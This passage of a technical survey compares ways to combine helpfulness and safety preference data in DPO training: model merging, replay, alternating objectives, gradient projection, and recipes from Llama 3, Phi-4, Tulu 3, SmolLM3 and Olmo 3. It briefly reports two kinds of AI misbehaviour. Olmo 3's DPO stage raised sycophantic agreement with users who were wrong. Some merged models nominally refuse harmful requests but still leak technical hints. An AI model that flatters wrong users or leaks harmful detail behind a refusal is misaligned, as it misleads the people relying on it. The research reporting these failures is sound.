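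Merging specialists for the same three groups gives a comparison with more closely matched data. Six of the twelve existing merging methods scored higher than the final sequential model on Llama-3, but only weight averaging did on Mistral. RESM beat the sequential model on both, with gains of 14.56% on Llama-3 and 2.83% on Mistral. Like SPO's win over merged models, these results suggest that an ordinary merge is not reliably better than training in stages.

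### Safety and general performance in six languages

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) tested merging on multilingual data. They started with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model without safety training. They trained one specialist on general data, another on safety data, and a third model on a mix with about 15% safety data, then merged the two specialists in four ways. They did this separately for supervised fine-tuning and for DPO.

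GPT-4 judged the answers in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. The table shows the change in harmful answers relative to the starting model (more negative is better) and the win rate against that model on general questions.

| Method | Supervised, harmful answers | Supervised, win rate | DPO, harmful answers | DPO, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | −41.4% | 70.0% | −39.2% | 70.7% |
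| Mixture with 15% safety data | −56.6% | 67.4% | −54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | −64.4% | 64.8% | −68.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear average | −49.1% | 76.0% | −48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | −58.2% | 72.6% | −57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES | −45.2% | 74.9% | −65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES | −56.1% | 70.0% | −55.9% | 78.5% |

SLERP beats the mixture on both measures with either kind of training, while DARE-TIES does so only with DPO. TIES produces the safest merge but the lowest win rate with DPO, and the least safe merge with supervised fine-tuning. A merging method chosen for supervised models therefore may not suit DPO models.

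The mixture may be a weak baseline, because the DPO specialist trained only on safety data beat it by 13.5 points on harmful answers and 4 points on general questions. The safety data seems to have improved general quality as well, so a mixture with a larger safety share might have done much better. Aakanksha and colleagues tried several blend ratios for the merges but compared them with only one mixture. The safety specialist also did at least as well as the linear average and TIES on both measures. Of the DPO merges, only SLERP and DARE-TIES beat it on at least one.

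SLERP's success may have little to do with the method itself. It moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line:

$$\theta_{\text{SLERP}} = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2, \qquad w_1 = \frac{\sin((1-t)\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}, \quad w_2 = \frac{\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the angle between the two sets of weights and $t$ is the second model's share of the blend. Two models fine-tuned from the same start usually have almost identical weights, so the angle is tiny, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are close to $1-t$ and $t$, and the result is nearly a linear average. But Aakanksha and colleagues let the blend ratio vary across layers for every method except the linear average. That difference could explain most of SLERP's 9.2-point lead on harmful answers over the linear average of the DPO specialists.

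All four merges also reduced harmful answers less than mixing did in English, which is not visible in the averages across languages. The DPO mixture cut harmful English answers by 68.8%, while the merges cut them by 33.4% to 59.7%. The SLERP model gave about 40% more harmful English answers than the mixed model, and the linear average gave more than twice as many. SLERP's overall advantage comes from Hindi, Arabic, French and Russian.

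Merging the models before DPO rather than after it improved safety but lowered general performance. When Aakanksha and colleagues merged the supervised models with SLERP and then ran DPO on the result, harmful answers fell by 61.2% and the win rate was 74.0%. When they merged after DPO, harmful answers fell by 57.8% and the win rate was 78.0%. Safety may have improved because DPO, as the last training stage, could repair some of the damage from merging.

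They also used TIES to merge supervised models trained on one language each. The merge of all six gave up to 6.6 points fewer harmful answers than a model trained on the languages together, and its win rate was up to 3.8 points higher. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models improved the win rate by about 6 points more than merging all six, so adding specialized models can make a merge worse even when they all have the same training objectives.

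### Evidence from other kinds of training

Later studies mostly test merging under other conditions instead of repeating the two DPO comparisons. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), merged reinforcement-learning specialists scored in the same range as a model trained on all the tasks together. The specialists' task vectors were almost independent, with cosines of 0.06 to 0.10. Where two specialists had changed the same weight, the signs of their changes matched 51.9% of the time, which is about what chance would produce, so there was little to gain from methods that search for conflicting signs. Matching joint training is a more modest result than the wins in the two DPO papers, but it would still be useful to a developer who can't pool the data.

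*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning merged better than models post-trained in other ways, whatever the merging method or base model. It attributes this partly to training on the model's own answers and partly to learning from good and bad answers together. DPO always learns from both good and bad answers, but the answers in public preference datasets usually come from other models. Specialists trained on their own answers might therefore merge better than those in the experiments above.

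The results are weaker when the specialists were not designed to be merged. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, combined up to twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four models and tested them on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model, generally by less than 1%, while TIES and merging by singular vectors typically brought no notable improvement. The settings may partly explain the TIES result, because Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of changes and multiplied the merged change by 0.1, which kept the model close to its starting point. Their benchmarks cover knowledge and reasoning, not safety, but the results suggest that a more elaborate method won't necessarily merge better.

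Merging can weaken safety in ways that an average score does not reveal. *AlignMerge* (2025) gives examples of models merged by simple methods that nominally refuse a harmful request but then describe at length what people typically do in such a situation, or that leak technical hints. The paper uses these examples to promote its own merging method, so they are not evidence of how often such failures occur.

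Mixing and merging can also be combined. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) trained one supervised model on 70% mathematics and 30% code, trained another on the reverse, and merged the two. In related tests on models that can answer with or without written reasoning, merges of pure specialists tended to follow the dominant specialist whatever the prompt requested, while models trained on mixtures kept the two modes apart better. The DPO equivalent would be to include some safety pairs in the helpfulness specialist's training data and some helpfulness pairs in the safety specialist's. Each loss would then penalise at least some changes that harm the other objective, which separate training never does.

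## Replay, alternation and other ways to protect earlier objectives

Replay protects an earlier objective by mixing some of its preference pairs into the second-stage data. Other methods alternate between objectives throughout training or restrict how a later stage can change the weights.

### How much old data to replay

Suppose a developer has trained a model on 9,000 helpfulness pairs and now wants to train it on 9,000 harmlessness pairs in batches of 32. Training is sequential if this second stage includes no helpfulness pairs, and it gets closer to mixed DPO as the developer adds more of them.

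| Helpfulness pairs replayed | Share of stage 2 data | Average per batch | Steps in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 281 |
| 900 | 9% | 3 | 309 |
| 3,000 | 25% | 8 | 375 |
| 9,000 | 50% | 16 | 563 |

The first row is sequential DPO. The last row uses the same data as mixed DPO, but the model has already had one pass over the helpfulness pairs, so in total it trains on the helpfulness pairs twice and the harmlessness pairs once.

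For replay, the developer must store the old prompts with both answers, plus the reference model's two log-probabilities for each pair. The reference model can be the original model $\pi_0$ or the finished first-stage model $\pi_1$. With $\pi_0$, replay has the same target on the helpfulness prompts as the first stage did, so it only has to restore what later training undid. With $\pi_1$, the target includes the helpfulness score twice, so replay trains helpfulness further.

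The worked pair from the introduction shows how the choice of reference model affects replay. The pair's margin against $\pi_0$ was 0.5 after helpfulness training and 0.3 after some harmlessness training. At 0.3, replay gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.43 with $\pi_0$ as the reference and 0.55 with $\pi_1$. Once the margin is back at 0.5, the weights are 0.38 and 0.50. Replay therefore gives the pair more weight with $\pi_1$ as the reference, even after the margin has fully recovered.

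*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) trains a model in repeated rounds on its own answers, ranked by its implicit reward, and mixes in the original preference data because that reward is imperfect. In each round, the model from the previous round is the reference for both the original and the new preference pairs.

Updating the reference model does not replace replay, because the DPO loss uses the reference only on the pairs in the data. *φ-DPO* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, presents the previous model as protection against forgetting, but its pairs also mark a forgotten output as the rejected answer, so its data penalise forgetting directly.

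*Online DPO* (2024) also stores a little data from each task, but uses it to decide how to combine the tasks' separate LoRA updates. A developer who no longer has the old pairs can build substitutes. *Thomson* (2026) describes a "rehearsal" DPO stage for abilities that earlier training had weakened, using prompts from public datasets and newly generated answers.

### LifeAlign: replay with a different loss and filtered updates

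Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combine replay with two other protections in *LifeAlign*. Their replay memory has a fixed size, and they shuffle its contents into the data for each new task. After each task, they add a random 20% of its data to the memory and remove the oldest examples if the memory is full, so the first objective loses its examples first.

The first protection is a change to the loss. With $m$ for the reward margin, it becomes

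$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^2 \log \sigma(m)$$

The extra factor reduces the influence of pairs that the model already separates well. Differentiating both losses gives these gradient weights:

| Reward margin | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| LifeAlign | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.005 |

At a margin of zero, the extra factor in Li and colleagues' loss is only 0.25 and the gradient is 60% of DPO's, although they describe the loss as nearly identical to DPO's for pairs with a margin of zero or less. The loss also needs a reference model from before any preference training, which Li and colleagues appear to use, so that well-learned old pairs have a high margin and little influence. If the reference were updated before each stage, these pairs would start the stage with a margin of zero, just like new pairs.

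The second protection filters the LoRA update after each task. It keeps only the singular vectors with the largest singular values, as many as are needed to account for 90% of the sum of squared singular values. It then halves the part of the update that lies along the updates from earlier tasks.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on six tasks in this order: instruction-following from Capybara-Preferences, question answering from HC3, harmlessness and then helpfulness from HH-RLHF, safety from Safe-RLHF, and truthfulness from TruthfulQA. Training included three epochs each of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so DPO may not have caused all the forgetting. The table shows average scores from a DeepSeek model acting as judge. The first column can be calculated from the other two.

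| Method | Right after each task | After all six tasks | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 47.4 | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| Replay | 54.7 | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 56.3 | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| One model per task | 54.8 | – | – |
| All tasks together | – | 57.0 | – |

Replay raised the final score by 9.4 points over plain sequential training, but only about 2.1 of those came from less forgetting. The rest came from higher scores right after each task, perhaps because old examples helped with new tasks or because replay added training steps. LifeAlign gained another 8.3 points, mostly from less forgetting. But it only matched training on all the tasks together, so a developer who still has all the data has little reason to use it.

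The filter contributed more than the loss. In a separate comparison, scores on earlier tasks fell by 7.0 points with replay alone, by 4.5 with replay and the new loss, and hardly at all with replay and the filter. The filter also makes every update smaller, which might explain its benefit, but Li and colleagues do not report a run that only scaled down the updates.

The advantage over replay was 3.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 0.7 on Mistral 7B, where replay already limited the loss on earlier tasks to 2.6 and 3.5 points.

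### COPR: fixed targets for old examples

Ordinary DPO has a weakness when it reuses a small set of old pairs. Its loss keeps falling as their margins grow, so the model can overfit them. *COPR* (2024) instead gives every ranked set of answers a fixed target. For task $t$, the target for the listed answers to a prompt is

$$P_t^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

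where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the model before that task and the score $r$ depends only on an answer's rank. With two answers, the scores are +0.5 and −0.5, which is equivalent to a target reward margin of exactly 1. Old examples keep their original targets, so the reference for them does not move.

COPR trains on each new task under a constraint for each earlier task. The average KL divergence from the old targets, measured on the stored examples, must not rise above its level at the start of the stage. If it does, the weight on that constraint grows until the model is back within the limit. The limit is reset at each stage, so the constraints in a third stage don't require the model to recover what it lost in the second.

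The main experiment trained Llama-7B on HH-RLHF questions, then on summaries of Reddit posts, then on positive continuations of film reviews. The replay methods kept 5% of the old data. For HH-RLHF this is 1,760 examples, or 11% of the data in the summary stage if each example appears once. Reward models and a sentiment classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Method | HH-RLHF | Summaries | Reviews | Change on earlier tasks |
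|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.860 | 0.783 | 0.679 | −0.029 |
| RLHF retrained on all data | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | – |

COPR forgets at least as much as DPO with replay, but it has higher final scores on all three tasks because it learns each task better initially.

Most of the protection came from replaying old examples. The average final score was 0.700 without them, 0.755 with ordinary replay of the same loss, and 0.774 with the full method. Keeping 1% of the old data, or about 350 HH-RLHF examples, gave 0.764, and keeping 10% gave 0.784. A small memory may be enough here because the tasks do not require opposite behaviour. Helpfulness and harmlessness are both part of the first task, so the experiment does not show how much replay would protect one from the other.

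### Alternating between objectives

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, study DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning. They measure how far a model's weighted sum of the two losses is from the lowest possible value. For a simplified language model with fixed features for each answer, they prove that some datasets leave sequential training a constant distance from this optimum, however long both stages last. The theorem does not show that typical datasets behave this way.

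ALRIGHT, one of two methods proposed for training on both objectives in one run, makes each step a DPO update with probability $\lambda$ and a supervised update otherwise. Under the same simplified model, its distance from the optimum shrinks at least as fast as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, up to a constant factor.

**MAXRIGHT** chooses which objective to update by measuring how far each current loss is above its best achievable value. It multiplies the two gaps by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ and updates the objective with the larger result. For example, when $\lambda$ is 0.5, if the DPO loss is 0.20 above its best and the supervised loss is 0.10 above its best, the next update uses DPO. Finding the best losses requires extra computation for separate runs, but a developer can reuse them for other values of $\lambda$. MAXRIGHT can save computation by comparing the losses only occasionally,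 but waiting 1,000 steps between comparisons made training swing between the objectives.

Fernando and colleagues tested these methods on Llama-3-8B, with HH-RLHF for DPO and instruction data written by GPT-4 for supervised fine-tuning. The win rate compares the model's answers with those in the HH-RLHF test set, using GPT-4-Turbo as judge. MMLU tests general knowledge. Each figure is the average over three settings of the balance between objectives.

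| Method | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 60.7% | 72.9% |
| Both losses at every step | 84.8% | 73.0% |
| ALRIGHT | 87.1% | 74.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 85.5% | 73.3% |

All three joint methods beat sequential training by at least 24 points in win rate, and the differences among them are small and vary by setting. The MMLU gains are less consistent than Fernando and colleagues suggest, since each of their methods scored below sequential training in one of the three settings. Computing both losses at every step took up to 58% longer than sequential training, while the two alternating methods took about as long as sequential training.

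To see how far the proof applies to two DPO datasets, suppose there is one prompt with two answers, and the first dataset always prefers A while the second always prefers B. With equal weights, the pooled loss is lowest when the model favours neither answer more than it originally did. Let beta be 1, and suppose the first stage creates a margin of 5 in favour of A.

If the second stage is equally long and uses $\pi_1$ as its reference, it moves the margin back by 5 and ends exactly at the pooled optimum. If it uses $\pi_0$ instead, it ends with a margin of about 4.96 in favour of B, almost as if the first stage had never happened. Sequential DPO can therefore leave a lasting gap, but updating the reference can remove it. Supervised fine-tuning has no reference model and trains the model to reproduce its data, so the proof is closer to the $\pi_0$ case.

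A model can also have a pooled loss above the minimum without having forgotten anything. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, ideal sequential DPO keeps the full helpfulness score. But its pooled loss is 0.698, above the minimum of 0.690, because mixed DPO averages preference probabilities instead of adding scores.

The savings in computation also do not apply to training on two preference datasets. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO need different data formats and losses, but two preference datasets can share a batch. With two DPO datasets, ALRIGHT is mixed DPO with each batch drawn from one dataset, and MAXRIGHT is close to AutoMixAlign, which also compares losses with those of specialist models.

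### OrthAlign: restricting the directions of later updates

Some methods restrict the weight changes instead of using old examples in the second-stage batches. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this in four steps.

1. Train a LoRA adapter on the first objective and decompose its weight change into singular vectors.
2. Separate the output directions that this change uses from those it leaves almost unused.
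3. Choose how many unused directions to open to the next objective. The method artificially strengthens a number of them, checks how much reward remains on the first objective's data, and takes the largest number that stays within a set tolerance.
4. Train on the next objective, removing the part of every gradient that lies outside the chosen directions.

The last step multiplies each gradient by $\hat U \hat U^\top$, where $\hat U$ is the matrix of chosen directions. If a gradient has a component of 3 along a used direction and 4 along a chosen one, only the component of 4 remains.

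Lin and colleagues normally require at least two thirds of the original reward to remain. Their harmlessness adapter used 16 directions, and their reported rewards would allow about 12 more directions. The method still needs a sample of the old data for step 3.

A supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 was trained on Safe-RLHF for harmlessness and HelpSteer2 for helpfulness. Harmlessness was measured as the share of answers to AdvBench prompts that a safety classifier judged safe, and helpfulness as a win rate on AlpacaEval.

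| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO | 71.2% | 60.2% |
| DPO with projection | 93.8% | 65.7% |
| SPO | 71.2% | 61.2% |
| SPO with projection | 92.9% | 67.3% |

The projection improved both objectives, which is surprising because it gives the second stage less freedom. This is possibly because ordinary DPO trained too aggressively for three epochs and the restriction limited the damage. With truthfulness as a third stage, the projection raised harmlessness, the first objective, from 51.9% to 91.3%, lowered helpfulness from 72.9% to 68.8%, and changed truthfulness by about one point.

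Projection protects helpfulness less well than harmlessness. On UltraFeedback and Safe-RLHF, the helpfulness win rate was 77.2% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 61.9% for one trained with projection on helpfulness and then harmlessness. In the opposite order, harmlessness was 88.1%, close to the 90.4% of a model trained only on harmlessness. Lin and colleagues call the method robust to training order because the averages are similar, but helpfulness differs by 9 points between the two orders.

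### What projection adds if updates are already nearly orthogonal

Bhandari and colleagues found forgetting even though second-stage gradients and adapter changes were almost at right angles to the first objective's. If those measurements are right, removing the small remaining overlap should change little. But they may be wrong, because the angle between adapters partly reflects random initial weights. Bhandari and colleagues also note that rescaling a LoRA adapter can change the angle. For example, doubling one of its matrices and halving the other changes the measured direction but leaves the model the same. OrthAlign avoids the rescaling problem by decomposing the product of the two matrices.

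Projection could also help by avoiding weight changes to which the old objective is especially sensitive. Suppose the old loss has zero gradient and a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.005 in the second. If both directions are at right angles to the first-stage update, we cannot detect this difference by measuring their angles to that update.

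The theory in *OrthAlign* assumes that the directions with the highest curvature are left unchanged, and it bounds the effect of changes in other directions. The printed theorem limits improvement, because it applies to a score where higher is better, but it limits damage if the score is read as a loss. However, the algorithm chooses directions using the first-stage weight change instead of the curvature. The two may be related, but a direction the first stage left unused is not guaranteed to be safe to change.

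The restriction may help mainly by allowing fewer changes overall. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of available directions from 12 to 26, harmlessness fell from 93.8% to 81.3%, even though all the directions were meant to be unused by the first objective. Keeping new updates at right angles to the old one was therefore not enough to protect the first objective.

A comparison with randomly chosen directions would help separate the two effects. In a matrix with 4,096 output dimensions, a random direction has on average 0.4% of its squared length within the 16 directions of the first update. Twelve random directions would therefore be almost as orthogonal to that update as OrthAlign's. If they protected harmlessness equally well, a smaller adapter or a lower learning rate in the second stage might provide much of the same benefit.

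## How published model recipes combine preference datasets

Most developers of leading models don't disclose their preference pairs, as Djuhera and colleagues point out, so complete recipes come mainly from open models. Meta describes its recipe in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and Microsoft describes its own in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) describes recipes for two model families in *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025). Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) covers a model with only 3 billion parameters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of models that agree too readily with users, describes the make-up of Olmo 3's preference data.

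A dash in the table marks a point that these descriptions leave open.

| Model | DPO schedule | Safety pairs | Merging | Training after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Six rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with several aims pooled in each | Yes, with harmless borderline prompts | Averages of models trained with different data or settings | Another round, until the sixth |
| Phi-4 | Two DPO stages | In both stages | – | None |
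| Tulu 3 | One pooled run | Yes | Tried on supervised models, not adopted | Reinforcement learning |
| SmolLM3 | One pooled run of a DPO variant | – | Average of several checkpoints, then 10% of an older one | None |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | One stage on three kinds of pairs | – | – | Reinforcement learning |

Every recipe pools at least some of its data. Even Llama 3 and Phi-4 combine several aims within a round or stage. This is weak evidence that pooling works better, because developers rarely report how the alternative would have scored.

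### Phi-4: two stages with different kinds of pairs

After supervised fine-tuning, Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 250,000 pairs whose answers are single tokens, then on about 842,000 pairs of complete answers.

To make the single-token pairs, Microsoft used problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. It took a partial solution, sampled many continuations and counted how many succeeded. A token is "pivotal" if adding it changes the success rate sharply. Suppose half of the continuations from a partial solution succeed, but 75% succeed if the next token is "negative" and 25% if it is "(a". The prompt for the pair is the question plus the partial solution, "negative" is the preferred answer, and "(a" is the rejected one. Microsoft argues that pairs of complete solutions give a noisier signal, because a correct solution can contain tokens that made success less likely, and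 DPO rewards those too.

For the second stage, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Microsoft's model answered prompts from public datasets, and GPT-4o scored the answers for accuracy, style and detail. Pairs meant to improve safety and reduce hallucination make up 1.2% of the first-stage data and 5.2% of the second-stage data, so the model trains on safety in both stages, much as it would with replay.

Microsoft also tested each stage without the other. The last column adds the separate effects of the two stages to the score before DPO.

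| Benchmark | Before DPO | Stage 1 only | Stage 2 only | Both stages | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 | 81.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| ArenaHard (open questions) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| IFEval (instruction-following) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 59.8 |
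| DROP (reading) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 | 75.1 |

The second stage lowers the DROP score by 11.0 points even when the model has skipped the first, so the fall from 86.1 to 75.5 may not be forgetting. The new data lower the score about equally with or without the earlier training, as in the HH-RLHF experiments of Bhandari and colleagues. Microsoft also considers DROP's scoring too simple to reflect the model's real performance, so part of the fall may come from a change in how the model words its answers.

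Stage 2 preserves almost all of the first stage's gain on MATH. It also adds 8.9 points on ArenaHard, although GPT-4 judges that benchmark and a closely related model labelled the training pairs. The 2.5-point gain on GPQA is less convincing because the test has only 198 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points.

These results support using both kinds of pairs, but they don't show that staging them was better than pooling them. Testing that would take a run on all 1.09 million pairs together and another with the stages reversed. One argument for staging is that a single-token pair usually produces a much smaller gradient than a pair of long answers, so the long answers might dominate training if the pairs were pooled. The comparison also has no safety score for each stage, so it can't show whether 1.2% and 5.2% were enough.

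### Llama 3: six rounds that may not be sequential DPO

For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, collecting new human comparisons for each round. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the supervised step as training the pre-trained model. If Meta restarted from the pre-trained model in every round, this was not sequential DPO, because each model went through only one DPO stage. Earlier rounds would then have influenced the final model only through its training data.

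In each round, Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data collected so far, then used it to choose the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers to a prompt for supervised fine-tuning. Older preferences could therefore still influence the new model, even though the DPO step used only the latest comparisons. Meta used the latest comparisons because their answers came from recent models and so resembled what the model in training would write. A developer who runs DPO only on recent data, without such a reward model, would lose this indirect replay of older preferences.

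In each round, Meta pooled comparisons for different capabilities. Its safety pairs included adversarial prompts and borderline ones, which sound risky but deserve a helpful answer, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend. Meta tested several ratios of adversarial, borderline and helpfulness examples and chose different mixes for different model sizes, but did not report scores for these DPO mixes. In supervised fine-tuning, its 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to be comparably safe, so a ratio that works for one model size may be wrong for another.

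Safety pairs worked particularly well when their two answers were very different. Sasaki and Sato's analysis suggests that such pairs also change more of the weights, which could harm other objectives. The ordinary DPO loss allows the probability of the preferred answer to fall. Partly to prevent this, Meta added a loss term that trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer.

### Tulu 3: one pooled run

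Ai2 combined several aims into each preference label before pooling any datasets. For most prompts, it adapted the UltraFeedback method, using newer models to write the answers and GPT-4o to rate them on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating was labelled preferred, and a random answer with a lower average was labelled rejected. If one answer is rated 5, 5, 3 and 3 and another 4, 4, 5 and 5, the second is preferred because it averages 4.5 rather than 4.0, although it is less helpful. Using a single label avoids contradictions within a pair and, unlike using separate labels for each aim, reflects how far apart the ratings are.

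The final pool for the 8-billion-parameter model has 271,409 pairs from seven sources. Ai2 trained on them once, using a version of DPO that divides the log-probability terms by the length of the answer. Pooling made it simple to add or remove a source, and an 8B run took 10 hours on eight GPUs. If Ai2 had trained on each source in a separate stage, it would also have had to choose among 5,040 possible orders.

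*Tulu 3* reports 13 of the mixtures that Ai2 tried, with average benchmark scores from 60.84 to 62.27. Adding preference pairs for precise instruction-following to the best mixture lowered its average from 62.27 to 61.99, but Ai2 kept them in the 8B pool because they improved that skill. Similar sets for mathematics and code didn't improve even the benchmarks for those skills, so Ai2 left them out.

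The evidence on safety data is less clear. One mixture included CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should not comply with, and scored 61.17. The two closest mixtures without it scored 61.76 and 61.83, but each also lacked another dataset. These scores average all the skills, so they don't show how CoCoNot affected safety.

The best mixture can also depend on other settings, such as the learning rate. Ai2's final mixture for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 3.2 points higher than an earlier one at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, but 1.6 points lower at $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Comparing the mixtures at a single learning rate could therefore have led Ai2 to choose the wrong data, and other published comparisons of mixtures may have the same problem. Djuhera and colleagues later drew on the Tulu data and four other datasets to build UltraMix.

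### Safety scores fell during Tulu 3's DPO stage

Ai2 tested the models after every training stage. The safety score is the average of six tests, and AlpacaEval 2 measures the quality of general answers. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model size and measure | Before DPO | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
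| 70B, safety | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 70B, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| 405B, safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| 405B, AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

DPO greatly improved general answers but lowered safety at every model size, even though Ai2 used safety prompts in this stage. One possible reason is that none of GPT-4o's four ratings measures harmlessness.

The share of safety pairs may also have been too small. Ai2 lists 63,695 prompts about safety and non-compliance among those it used for DPO, but the full list is longer than either the 8B or the 70B pool, so this count doesn't give the share in either one. About 116,000 pairs in the 8B pool reuse prompts from supervised fine-tuning. If those prompts had the same proportions as the supervised data, safety pairs would make up about 5% of the pool.

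Neither explanation is certain. Ai2 would have needed a run with a separate safety stage to test whether the pooled schedule was the cause, and a run with more safety pairs to test whether the ratio was.

### Later pooled recipes: SmolLM3 and Olmo 3

SmolLM3 can answer with or without written reasoning, and Hugging Face pooled preference data for both modes. It used the Tulu 3 preference data for direct answers and generated new pairs for reasoning, with Qwen3-32B writing the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. It trained the model with Anchored Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO that it found more stable.

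The trained model did worse on long documents. Hugging Face traced the problem to an earlier stage of reasoning training, but the preference data, which contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens, had not helped. To fix this, Hugging Face averaged several preference-trained checkpoints, then merged the result with a checkpoint from before supervised fine-tuning, using weights of 90% and 10%. This restored the base model's score on RULER, a long-document benchmark, for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Like P-SACPO, the merge mainly undoes part of the later training.

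Meta got better results with short preference data. Its DPO stage did not harm performance on long documents as long as the supervised model already handled them well, possibly because DPO took fewer steps than supervised fine-tuning. Developers can't rely on this, but it suggests that a DPO stage with few steps may preserve an ability even when the preference data don't cover it.

Olmo 3's DPO data have three parts:

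- 125,000 pairs with preferred answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected answers from Qwen3-0.6B
- 125,000 pairs with labels from a GPT judge
- 10,000 pairs from conversations with several turns

*Olmo 3* reports that the two large parts improved different tasks and that their gains were complementary, which supports using both. But the pool also increased sycophantic agreement, which neither part was meant to change. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model agreed with users who were wrong more than twice as often as before. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less of this behavior than training only on the Qwen pairs. A developer who tuned the ratio on ordinary benchmarks would not have noticed this difference.

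### Reinforcement learning after DPO

Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 apply reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) after DPO, which rewards a model only when a program can confirm that its answer is correct. Ai2's RLVR data for Tulu 3 contain about 30,000 prompts, half in mathematics and half in instruction-following, with none for safety. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, but only on its answers to these prompts. As with a second DPO stage on new data, the objective does not directly preserve behaviour on safety prompts.

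In practice, the balance changed little. RLVR lowered the safety average by 1.7 points at 8B and 0.7 at 70B, and raised it by 1.2 at 405B, so DPO caused most of the decline at the two smaller sizes. Ai2 evaluated a checkpoint every 40 to 100 steps and kept the one that scored best on its development tests, which include safety. The changes might have been larger without this selection.

RLVR can repair losses in the skills it trains. In the 405B model, DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3. But RLVR did not remove the sycophantic agreement that Olmo 3 7B had acquired during DPO. Developers who run RLVR after DPO should therefore judge a DPO mixture by the scores after both stages. They may also be able to give mathematics a smaller share of the preference data and safety a larger one, although none of these recipes tests that.

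Reinforcement learning can also replace DPO, but Meta and Ai2 had practical reasons not to use it for general preferences. Meta found that DPO needed less compute than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and produced models that followed instructions better. In Ai2's comparison, PPO scored slightly lower and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. Ai2 had not tuned the reward model that PPO used, so PPO might do better with more work. A developer who switches has to set the balance again through the rewards and training prompts, because reinforcement learning has no direct equivalent to a ratio of preference pairs.
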